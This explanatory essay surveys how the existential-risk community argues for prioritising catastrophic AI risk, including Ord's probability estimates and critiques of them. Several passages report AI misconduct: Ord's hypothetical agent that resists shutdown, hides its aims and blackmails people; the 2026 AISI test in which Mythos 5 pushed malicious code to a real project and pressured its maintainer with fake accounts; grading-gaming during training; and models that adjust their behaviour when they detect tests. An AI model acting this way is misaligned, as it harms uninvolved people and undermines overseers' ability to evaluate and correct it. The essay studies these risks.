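# How the existential-risk community argues that catastrophic AI risk should be the governance priority

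## Who are the existential-risk community, and what do they mean by catastrophic risk?

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. The existential-risk community is an informal network of philosophers, computer scientists and policy researchers who study such risks and regard advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as one of the gravest. They want governments to treat AI risk as a high priority. They have read the same few texts, and many have worked at the same few institutes and received funding from the same donors.

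### The institutes and their people

Much of the existential-risk community began at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005, at first for three years. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024), who worked at the early institute, recalls a director and three salaried researchers who wrote a good deal about the ethics of human enhancement and sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. AI became the main subject later, partly by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI kept growing, and he published it as a separate book, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. It became a bestseller, and FHI's income rose sharply afterwards.

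Much of the new money came from donors close to effective altruism, a movement and field of research that looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. It took shape in Oxford around the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and Ord worked at FHI. An early paper by Ord compared health programmes in poor countries and found that their cost-effectiveness differed by orders of magnitude, so a donor who failed to compare them could easily lose 99% of the good the money might have done. According to Sandberg, effective altruists adopted FHI's concern with existential risk, and FHI began to choose its topics by asking where its work would make the most difference. The foundation Open Philanthropy became the institute's most important funder, granting it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's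 Faculty of Philosophy.

A large part of it went unspent. FHI had about 40 staff just before the pandemic, but the Faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and declined to renew the remaining contracts in late 2023. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds", and Sandberg gives a longer account along the same lines, describing a fast-moving group inside a slow and rigid faculty. Oxford called the decision difficult and praised the institute's work in a statement partly reproduced in a LessWrong forum post, *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down 2005 2024*. The detailed account therefore comes from FHI's side. Bostrom has since founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, where he is director of research, according to his biography in *Media resources and contact information*.

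One part of FHI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had already left the university in 2021 to escape the same faculty's restrictions. FHI's researchers had come to think that even a full technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because somebody would still have to get developers to adopt it. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, joined in 2017 to work on that problem, and his group became GovAI in 2018, with five full-time researchers. GovAI has since reached the size FHI had at its peak. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 40 full-time staff, spending of $11.9 million and a new main office in London, with Ben Garfinkel as executive director. (The report also calls 2025 GovAI's first full year as an independent organisation, which probably refers to its legal form and finances.) GovAI is still tied to effective altruism's donors, and its funders include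 Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy.

People who passed through these groups now work well outside academia, and the community's ideas no longer depend on one philosophy department. Dafoe remains an affiliate, according to GovAI's *Allan Dafoe*, but he works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that build the most advanced systems. Longterm Wiki's *Allan Dafoe* gives his title as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance. Jade Leung, a project manager at GovAI in 2018, was by late 2025 the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Another GovAI researcher, Markus Anderljung, served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Critics may see such careers as a sign of capture, and sympathisers as a sign of success.

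The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is an American non-profit that did not originate at Oxford. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, signed its best-known publication as executive director.

### Four texts

Most of the community's public argument rests on four publications. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) is a philosophical article in the journal *Global Policy*, written for scholars and for people deciding where altruistic effort should go. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) is a research agenda, a long and dense catalogue of open questions for "scholars, policymakers, and philanthropists who prioritize addressing extreme stakes". *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) is a book for general readers, which Sandberg calls the first book-length treatment of existential risk for a wide audience. The *Statement on AI Risk* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) is a single sentence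 with a long list of signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center meant it to help experts voice their most severe worries to journalists, policymakers and the public.

Each text addressed a wider audience than the one before, and the last contains almost no argument. The case for priority relies on the expected-value calculations in Bostrom's article, and Ord's book gives numerical estimates for the individual risks. Dafoe's agenda needs to be read carefully as evidence of what the community believes, because its preface warns that a focus on extreme risks does not necessarily imply that they are probable or the most important ones. Dafoe was writing for readers who had already chosen to focus on extreme risks.

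### What makes a risk existential

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature end of intelligent life that began on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He distinguishes such risks from ordinary disasters by grading them on two scales, scope and severity. Scope runs from one person to a region or group, the whole living population, many generations, and all or nearly all future generations. Severity runs from barely noticeable to endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. Only a risk at the far end of both scales is existential. He treats the probability of a risk as a separate question.

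"Catastrophic risk" is a wider term than "existential risk" and covers any risk of very great harm on a world scale, whether or not the harm is permanent. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe, but it would not be an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. Bostrom wants to keep the two apart because he fears that research money would otherwise drift to global catastrophes that involve "little or no existential risk", since established disciplines know how to study them. Other writers use the terms more loosely. Dafoe, for example, writes of sources of "catastrophic risk" and means both wars that humanity might survive and permanent losses.

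Bostrom then divides existential risks into four classes, which he defines in relation to what he calls technological maturity. This is the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there. Civilisation might collapse and not recover, level off for good, or go through collapse and recovery again and again.
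- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that wastes most of the value it could have had and that nobody can afterwards put right. The flaw may be present from the start, or a good beginning may be bound to decay.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for ever. Bostrom thinks hostile extraterrestrials may be the main danger here, and he sets the class aside for practical purposes, since people today can affect it only by avoiding the other three.

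Bostrom uses "humanity" in an unusual sense, to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, whatever its species, so descendants who had changed beyond recognition would still count. If machines killed every human being and went on to build a rich civilisation, that would not obviously belong in his first class, human extinction. He puts a similar case, in which machines without consciousness replace biological minds, under flawed realization. The signatories of the 2023 statement presumably meant extinction in the plain sense that everybody dies.

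Bostrom concedes that calling a future "dismally" flawed requires a value judgement, so people with different values will disagree about which futures belong on the list. An observer could establish that humanity had died out, or had stopped short of technological maturity, without any view about what is good.

### A catastrophe that kills nobody

The clearest case of an existential catastrophe with survivors is a tyranny that rules every country and never ends. In a footnote, Bostrom mentions that constant surveillance of everyone and chemical manipulation of the brain might make its overthrow impossible. Nobody has to die, and the population might even be healthy and well fed. The case counts as permanent stagnation if the rulers forbid new technology, so that humanity stops advancing for good, and as flawed realization if they let technology advance to its limits but keep nearly everyone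 from a life worth having.

In this example, permanence is what makes the catastrophe existential. The dictatorships of the twentieth century killed millions of people, but the countries whose dictatorships fell still had a future, so those dictatorships were not existential catastrophes in Bostrom's sense. Writers on the subject use "lock-in" for the point at which a distribution of power, a set of values or an institution becomes effectively permanent. Lock-in is very hard to recognise from within. People in the fiftieth year of a world tyranny could not know whether it would last another fifty years or a million, and Bostrom observes that the longer the period, the more likely it is that something breaks the pattern.

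A measure against one kind of existential catastrophe can raise the chance of another. Bostrom considers the possibility that somebody will one day discover an easy way to cause enormous destruction, and that the only protection will be to monitor everybody. He adds that a world authority strong enough to do this would, without adequate safeguards, create the existential risk of a repressive totalitarian regime.

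### Misalignment, loss of control and AI governance

Dafoe distinguishes two kinds of work on advanced AI. AI safety deals with "the technical questions of how AI is built", while AI governance deals with the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, including those people's incentives, time and training. The label "AI governance" was still new when Dafoe spoke to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*. He gave "AI strategy" as the community's older name for the field and said its growth was about two years behind that of AI safety.

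Dafoe's agenda illustrates the division of labour with a hypothetical case in which a leading laboratory concludes that a big push of 6 to 24 months would probably give it superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research itself. Engineers would have to work out how to make such a system safe. Dafoe also asks what advice the laboratory, governments and the public would need then, and what international arrangements could keep firms and countries from racing. The two kinds of question are connected, because safety measures plausibly take time and money, and a laboratory in a race is short of time.

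Misalignment is the main worry on the technical side. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from what its makers, or humanity, want. Dafoe's agenda lists misaligned systems with broadly superhuman abilities as one of four sources of catastrophe, along with totalitarianism, great-power war and the erosion of values through competition. Makers and humanity can want different things. A system that faithfully served the world tyranny described above would be aligned with its owners but with almost no one else. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2020 that deciding who chooses a machine's values is harder than making the machine carry them out, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026).

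Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or overrule the AI systems they have built. Misalignment is a property of a system, and it can lead to loss of control if a capable system resists correction, but a misaligned program that its operators can switch off is only a fault. People might also lose control without any system resisting, by gradually handing over decisions until they could not run their economy or armed forces without the systems and no longer understood them well enough to overrule them.

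### The opposing view

Many researchers reject this way of setting priorities. They hold that governance should start from the harms AI already causes or is close to causing, such as discrimination by biased algorithms, intrusive surveillance and job loss, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from them. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender are among the best-known holders of this view. Huxiu attributes the split largely to a disagreement about technology. The safety camp expects AI with general human abilities soon, while its opponents have doubted that such AI is feasible. The two sides also differ politically. The critics deny that the technology is neutral and favour social and political remedies, and they think the safety camp looks to engineers instead. That last criticism fits Dafoe's wing of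 the community poorly, because institutions are its whole subject. GovAI puts threats to security at the centre of its research but also supports work on unemployment, inequality and privacy, because it considers the solutions to many of these problems "intertwined".

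## Why should a possible catastrophe outrank harms that are already happening?

The case for putting a possible catastrophe first combines a claim about how much humanity stands to lose, an estimate of how likely that loss is, and an argument that governments and companies will do too little about it unless pressed. The case is compatible with acknowledging that AI already harms people.

### How much humanity stands to lose

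The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A one in ten chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, so by this measure it beats saving 50 people for certain. Bostrom applies the method to the whole human future. He supposes that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and could support at least a billion people at a time. That comes to 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Now take a policy that lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸, or one chance in a hundred million. The expected gain is

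10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

so a change in the odds far too small to measure is worth as much as saving 100 million people.

Bostrom regards 10¹⁶ as the cautious figure. For a civilisation that spreads through space and runs minds on computers, his lower bound is 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Somebody who gives that figure only a 1% chance of being right should still, on his premises, value a risk reduction of 10⁻²⁰ at 10³⁰ lives. (Bostrom's own statement of this result, a hundred billion times a billion lives, is ten billion times too low, though nothing turns on it.)

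The sum depends on ethical assumptions that Bostrom states: lives usually have positive value, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person exists yet. It depends most on the last assumption, because someone who thinks that failing to create a person wrongs nobody has little reason to count the 10¹⁶ lives. Bostrom defends this assumption by quoting the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because only the second would cut off a history that has barely begun.

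Bostrom's practical conclusion is a rule of thumb he calls maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as at best a "prima facie suggestion" for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, and he accepts that there are moral ends other than preventing catastrophe. He intends it mainly as a guide to where scarce altruism should go. Governments also have duties to particular citizens, so anyone who wants to turn maxipok into public policy has to argue separately that it applies to governments.

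The arithmetic also has an awkward consequence. If the prize is large enough, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any certain good. Bostrom writes that one might conclude that the smallest cut in existential risk is worth more than definitely saving a billion lives. Philosophers call this the problem of fanaticism. Anybody who argued that their project slightly improves humanity's odds could claim money meant for hospitals, and if the claimed improvement were only 10⁻⁸, no evidence could prove them wrong. One way to avoid this is to hold that total value has an upper limit, so that a small enough chance of even the best future is not worth giving up a fixed, certain good. But a low enough limit would also shrink the astronomical numbers that gave Bostrom's calculation its force.

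Ord's simpler answer is that the probabilities are not tiny. This helps only partly, because the expected value of a law or grant depends on how much it changes the risk, and any single one may change even a large risk by only a minute amount.

### Worse futures that are not catastrophes

Maxipok now has critics inside the community. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, and Guive Assadi reject it in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought. They share Bostrom's concern for the long-term future but object that maxipok ignores every way of improving that future except avoiding catastrophe.

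Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to nothing, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, and so make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Let the future be worth 1 if humanity survives without the government. Then the choice is between

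- no world government: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99
- world government: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

The government gains 1% of the future's value by lowering extinction risk but loses 5%, a net loss of 4%. It is the right choice under maxipok anyway, because a future 5% worse than it might have been is still an OK outcome.

Whether the government is the better choice depends on the size of the risk. With a risk of 1 in 30, Ord's figure for engineered pandemics, the future without the government is worth about 0.97, which is still more than the future with it. With a risk of 1 in 10, his figure for AI, the future without the government is worth only 0.90, which is less than the future with it. So the example refutes maxipok as a general rule, but a very large risk can still justify a remedy with serious drawbacks, provided the remedy works.

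In his defence, Bostrom says the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and he suggests that many reasonably good civilisations would drift towards the best path over time. If so, a 5% flaw would not last, and the only thing worth changing would be the chance of ending up in the good group. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or different groups might divide the resources of space and use them well or badly, producing a full range of outcomes. MacAskill and Assadi add that nobody should be confident about any of these theories, and that averaging over them gives a range of intermediate values.

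That dispute seems hard to settle with evidence. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short summary of the paper, says that lock-in of values, institutions or power is at least as likely this century as extinction, and that people could influence what gets locked in. It adds that reducing existential risk loses none of its absolute value. In practice, the paper therefore rejects existential risk's claim to come before everything else, but it shifts priority to other long-term questions, many of them about AI, rather than to present harms as such.

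### How likely is it?

Ord's book gives his best guesses for the next hundred years.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

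AI makes up more than half of the total. Ord started from a chance of about 1 in 2 that AI able to outperform people at almost every task will arrive within the century, which he took to be the overall view of experts. His final figure of 1 in 10 for existential catastrophe from AI implies a chance of about 1 in 5 that such AI, if it arrives, leads to one (½ × ⅕ = 1/10).

Some data support the 1 in 2 figure, but they are shaky. In a 2016 survey, more than 300 machine-learning researchers gave an average 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. Among respondents who were asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the date was 2138.

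Ord bases the 1 in 5 on an argument, not a measurement. He imagines a highly capable agent trained to maximise a reward. Human values are too complex to write down as a reward, so the agent's goals will differ from what people want. It would get less reward if people switched it off or rewrote its goals, so it would have a reason to prevent both, to gather money and computing power, and to hide what it is doing until nobody can stop it. It would not need a robot body, because it could pay, persuade or blackmail people over the internet. Ord concedes that this is the most speculative case for a major risk in his book, but notes that half the researchers in the 2016 survey saw at least a 5% chance that the long-run effect of such AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction.

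Readers of the book have disagreed about what the 1 in 10 covers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a sympathetic commentary, lists five readings of "unaligned AI":

- systems that do not even try to do what their operators want
- systems that try and make catastrophic mistakes
- systems that serve their operators faithfully, but not the rest of humanity
- systems that follow what people think they value, when their real values are different
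- systems with no goals of their own that upset something else, such as the balance of nuclear deterrence

Ord's argument is mostly about the first of the five, machine takeover. If his 1 in 10 figure covers only that, the total risk from AI is higher, but if it covers all five, the risk of takeover is lower. The difference matters to governments because technical work on alignment would do nothing about an AI system that obeys a tyrant.

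The more basic objection is that nobody can check the estimates. Ord says that each could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means anything from about 1 in 30 to 3 in 10. The commentary finds even that range surprisingly narrow for such a subject. Ord also says that the numbers draw on more than the arguments in his book, so a reader cannot trace how he reached them. One critic of the book tried to do better by splitting the AI scenario into four steps and giving each a probability:

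- somebody builds AI that outperforms people at essentially everything: 50%
- the AI becomes able to take over: 10%
- it has a reason to: 10%
- it kills everyone or keeps control for good: 10%

These estimates multiply to 1 in 2,000, a two-hundredth of Ord's figure. The critic has serious reasons for such low numbers. Human intelligence has hardly changed in 10,000 years, while human power has grown enormously through cooperation and institutions, so intelligence alone may not bring power. Hitler and Stalin took over existing states, and their success owed more to political skill than to intellect. An AI also need not single-mindedly maximise anything.

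Other parts of the critique are out of date. It cites the failings of deep learning in 2020, such as poor generalisation from one task to another, as reasons to doubt that current methods could produce general AI. Breaking the estimate into steps makes it easier to argue about, but the probability of each step is still a guess, and multiplying different people's guesses gives very different answers. One person who replied to the critic gave the same four steps probabilities of 80%, 5%, 30% and 99%, which comes to about 1%. The same person preferred a version in which many AI systems act together, which merges the second and third steps, and got about 8%.

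Ord replies that even a sceptic who put the risk at 1 in 100 should regard it as a key global priority. This holds up fairly well even for people who give no weight to future generations. For simplicity, suppose the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people now alive. A 1 in 100 chance then means 80 million expected deaths over the century, or 800,000 a year. At Ord's 1 in 10, the figure is eight million a year. At the critic's 1 in 2,000, it is 40,000 a year, far fewer than die on the roads. So a government that cares only about living people has good reason to rank AI catastrophe very high if Ord is right, and much less reason if the critic is. Bostrom's calculation would put it first in either case, so the argument over probability matters most to people who do not accept that calculation.

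### How the probability estimate has fared

In his book, Ord said that both sides of the debate expected general AI to be decades away. He reviewed his risk estimates in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, where he gave no new figure for AI risk and called the picture mixed. The leading systems were now language models, which are not agents unless somebody makes them so, and the scenario in his book therefore did not directly apply. They had also been trained on a vast amount of text about human values, which left the problem of "making them care". Because they were trained on human writing, their abilities might level off near the human range. But the largest technology companies had also begun to race one another.

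Paul Christiano is much less calm. He formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and that a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about 1 in 3 if developers do not slow down.

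That is roughly Ord's figure for a whole century, but it covers only twelve months. The two are not strictly comparable, since a takeover might conceivably be reversible, and Christiano's number is as subjective as Ord's. Christiano's estimate has the advantage that part of it will soon be testable, because by late 2027 everyone will know whether superintelligence has arrived.

A recent test also provides some direct evidence of how current systems behave. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting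 incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted.

To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though less markedly. This is close to the gap Ord described in 2024 between knowing about human values and acting on them. It also weakens his reassurance that language models are not agents, because the model was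 working as one in this exercise. But the model was pursuing a task that people had set it, and the findings don't show a model seeking power for itself or resisting shutdown, which Ord's scenario requires.

Two other sets of tests looked for something closer to that scenario and did not find it. In October 2026, Google reported that its model Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it had tried to game its grading (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Earlier that year, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory, and confirmed no case of it (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

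These results are reassuring only to the extent that models behave the same way outside tests. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's argument that models can detect when they are being tested and already adjust their behavior to what they infer the evaluator wants. If he is right, clean results are weaker evidence of safety than they look, though bad results are less affected.

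Ord's estimate of a 1 in 2 chance that AI will outperform people within a century now looks low. If such AI is close to certain and nothing else changes, his reasoning puts the risk of catastrophe at nearly 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 10. The evidence on whether such AI would lead to catastrophe is mixed. Mythos 5 often attacked even when it could state that an attack would harm real people, but Google's tests of Argon and the institute's tests of four other models found no confirmed sabotage.

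### Why governments might neglect it

A large risk needs special priority only if it is being neglected, and Dafoe's agenda gives reasons to expect neglect. The harms of an AI catastrophe would fall across borders and generations, so a country or company that takes precautions gets only a small part of the benefit. Markets will not fix this, because future people cannot buy safety today. Preparation also takes time, and a government that waits for obvious damage may start too late. Ord adds that a developer who believed the risk was 10% might still go ahead if it expected to get most of the gains, and that states would find an AI treaty even harder to verify than one on bioweapons.

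One objection is that companies have a strong commercial reason to build AI that does what its users want. This incentive probably corrects many faults, but it works best for faults that customers notice and worst for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave without being stopped. It also gives a company little reason to fall behind its rivals for the sake of safety.

The claim that catastrophic AI risk is neglected was stronger in 2018 than it is now. In his 2024 talk, Ord described how quickly governments had moved. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety in 2023, and Britain and the United States set up national safety institutes. Extra attention does less good when a subject already has some, so this part of the case for priority has weakened. Governments may still not have done enough.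 Christiano told Patel that the leading laboratories could not keep a powerful system from leaking or being stolen, and that governance was probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. Ord had thought that society might need more than a couple of decades to prepare.

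## Where do surveillance, weapons and job loss rank beside loss of control?

The existential-risk community has never agreed on one ranking of the dangers of AI. Ord leaves surveillance and job loss to other books. Dafoe considers surveillance a possible cause of lasting tyranny, and some later writers think job loss alone could cause humanity to lose control of its future.

### Dafoe's four sources of catastrophe

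Dafoe's 2018 agenda names four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

- Robust totalitarianism: lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could move power from the public to elites, and above all to leaders. Democracies could slide into dictatorship too.
- Great-power war: AI might make striking first so advantageous, or shift the balance of power so far, that a country starts a preventive war. It might also speed up a crisis until people can no longer manage it.
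- Misaligned superhuman AI: such systems could cause extinction or another permanent loss, and Dafoe thinks this much likelier if laboratories or countries are racing.
- Erosion of values through competition: even in a world that escaped the other dangers, people might constantly have to give up what they care about in order to keep up with their rivals.

This list includes surveillance and autonomous weapons as tools of totalitarianism, and AI's other military effects as causes of war. It does not include job loss, although the agenda's abstract includes labour displacement among the risks that could pose "extreme governance challenges".

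The order of the list is not a ranking. Dafoe warns that extreme risks need not be the most important ones, and he tells readers not to expect strong advice about which work to prioritise. He says this is deliberate, because he thinks the field needs a vast range of work and people should specialise in what they are good at. He comes closest to ranking the topics when he says that AI's effect on international security is "potentially" the most important political question.

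He also leaves open how hard misalignment is to prevent. On the most optimistic view he describes, reliably preventing catastrophe would cost 1–10% as much as developing the system. On the most pessimistic, it would cost more than the development itself, perhaps much more. The ranking depends on this technical dispute, because tyranny and war could easily be the larger dangers if the optimists are right.

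### Surveillance, weapons and jobs in the agenda

Dafoe sees surveillance as both a danger and a possible safeguard, so on his view it can't simply be ranked as a danger. Search queries, emails, face recognition and location tracking may soon reveal a great deal about what people do, intend and feel, and who their friends are. Dafoe expects the first effect to be a shift of power towards whoever can use this information, which would plausibly strengthen authoritarian governments. But very intensive surveillance could also let countries check that their rivals are keeping an AI agreement or, in the case Bostrom considers, stop somebody from building a technology that could destroy the world. Dafoe hopes that encryption might soften the conflict with privacy, for example by letting a computer search data for evidence of a crime without decrypting it.

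Dafoe groups autonomous weapons with other near-term problems, such as AI-assisted hacking and political influence campaigns, and describes many of them as "lite" versions of the problems that more powerful AI may bring. He uses the label to argue that researchers should engage with these problems, since early solutions might serve as a foundation for later ones, though it may sound dismissive to somebody living under a drone war. He also worries that autonomous weapons could remove a check on dictators, who have needed officers and soldiers to carry out repression and could not be sure they would obey.

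Dafoe thinks AI is very likely to increase inequality, because it will displace middle-class workers, the replacement jobs tend to pay less, and a growing share of income will go to the owners of capital, who are fewer than the people who live on wages. He is interested mainly in the political effects. He cites research on Europe that found people more exposed to automation were more likely to support nationalist and radical-right parties, and an American study that found a correlation between exposure to automation and support for Donald Trump in 2016. These correlations don't prove that automation changed anyone's vote, but if it does change votes, job loss could affect what kind of government is in charge when much more powerful AI arrives.

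Dafoe adds that these questions about domestic politics, including surveillance, are generally less relevant if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, comes within ten years, presumably because slow political trends would not have time to matter. This fits poorly with his list of catastrophes, which puts totalitarianism first. It also makes the ranking depend heavily on forecasts. Someone who now expects AGI by 2028, ten years after the agenda was published, would spend less time on job loss if they followed this advice, though later writers have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion.

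### Ord's narrower subject

In the AI chapter of his book, Ord lists entrenched discrimination, mass unemployment, oppressive surveillance and violations of the norms of war, and says each could have a chapter or book of its own. He then moves on because his subject is existential risk, and he wants to know whether AI could do damage on that scale.

He thinks the most plausible existential risk from AI is a system seizing control, but he briefly mentions two others. People might hand over power to AI systems little by little, until much of the future serves inhuman values, or somebody might deliberately misuse an extremely powerful system. He acknowledges that experts disagree about which danger is greatest.

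Ord gives a 1 in 10 estimate for AI but no comparable figure for the harms he set aside, such as unemployment and discrimination. A reader who takes his estimate as a guide to policy could easily conclude that he ranks those harms low, though he does not say they matter little. Dafoe's agenda is less open to this misreading, since he at least asks how surveillance or inequality might contribute to something worse.

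### What researchers thought in 2020

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett tried to find out which dangers the community itself considered likeliest. In August 2020 they sent a survey to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied (56%). Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely it was that each of these had been the cause:

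- a single hostile superintelligent system that quickly gained the power to dominate the world
- several AI systems that developers had accidentally trained to seek influence
- AI systems that pursued easily measured goals instead of what people care about
- a war between humans that AI had made worse
- deliberate misuse of AI
- some other scenario

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. Respondents disagreed strongly despite these similar medians. Nearly two thirds gave at least three of the scenarios 10% or less, while every named scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about fair dice).

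The superintelligence, influence-seeking and easily-measured-goals scenarios all involve misaligned systems taking control of the future. The median respondent gave the three a combined probability of 50%, which is more than the sum of their separate medians because different respondents put most of their weight on different scenarios. Misalignment was therefore the largest single concern in 2020, but about half the probability went to other scenarios. In addition, 69% of respondents said they now thought the classic single-superintelligence scenario less likely than when they entered the field.

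The survey is dated, because it was done before chatbots came into general use. Its options did not include surveillance or job loss, so it does not show where respondents would have placed them. The question also assumed that a catastrophe had happened, so someone who thought the overall risk was 1% could have given the same answers as someone who thought it was 50%. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published only a shortened version of the results and said they would do many things differently another time.

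### Harms without a culprit

The year before, the community had begun to change how it classified risks. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that most analysts divided the dangers into misuse, where somebody uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend. They added structural risk, where a technology changes people's incentives or surroundings in ways that lead to harm even if nobody is malicious and every system works as intended.

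Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which made the war more likely and larger. Historians still debate this interpretation, but it doesn't require any railway to have malfunctioned. AI could do something similar by helping a country find its rival's hidden nuclear missiles. A rival that feared losing its missiles might escalate first in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself.

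Zwetsloot and Dafoe put job displacement and the loss of privacy in the same category as this nuclear danger. Companies replace workers when machines become cheaper, and collect personal data when doing so becomes easy and profitable. Punishing one company would change little because its competitors face the same incentives, so the remedy has to be a rule that binds all of them.

The categories overlap in practice. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that frequent braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The death looked like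 an accident but had a structural cause. Competition can therefore contribute to both "present harms" and "catastrophic risks", and some of the same laws might reduce both.

### When nobody needs people

The most ambitious attempt to connect job loss with existential risk came six years later. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control without any AI system plotting to take it. According to the paper, economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions depend on their work. A ruler who starves the workforce soon loses the economy and the army. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending, much of it funded by wages, makes up about 70% of the economy.

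AI that did nearly all work better and more cheaply would end this dependence, step by step:

1. Companies that keep people in charge lose to companies that hand decisions to AI.
2. Wages shrink, and with them people's power to shape the economy through what they buy or by going on strike.
3. Governments come to live on taxes from AI profits and have less reason to care what citizens want.
4. The companies that gain from all this use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more of it.

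In the milder of two scenarios Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich, through benefits or the shares they own, but gradually lose their say over what the economy is for. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they cannot afford necessities. Even the mild scenario could be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because humanity would have lost most of its potential.

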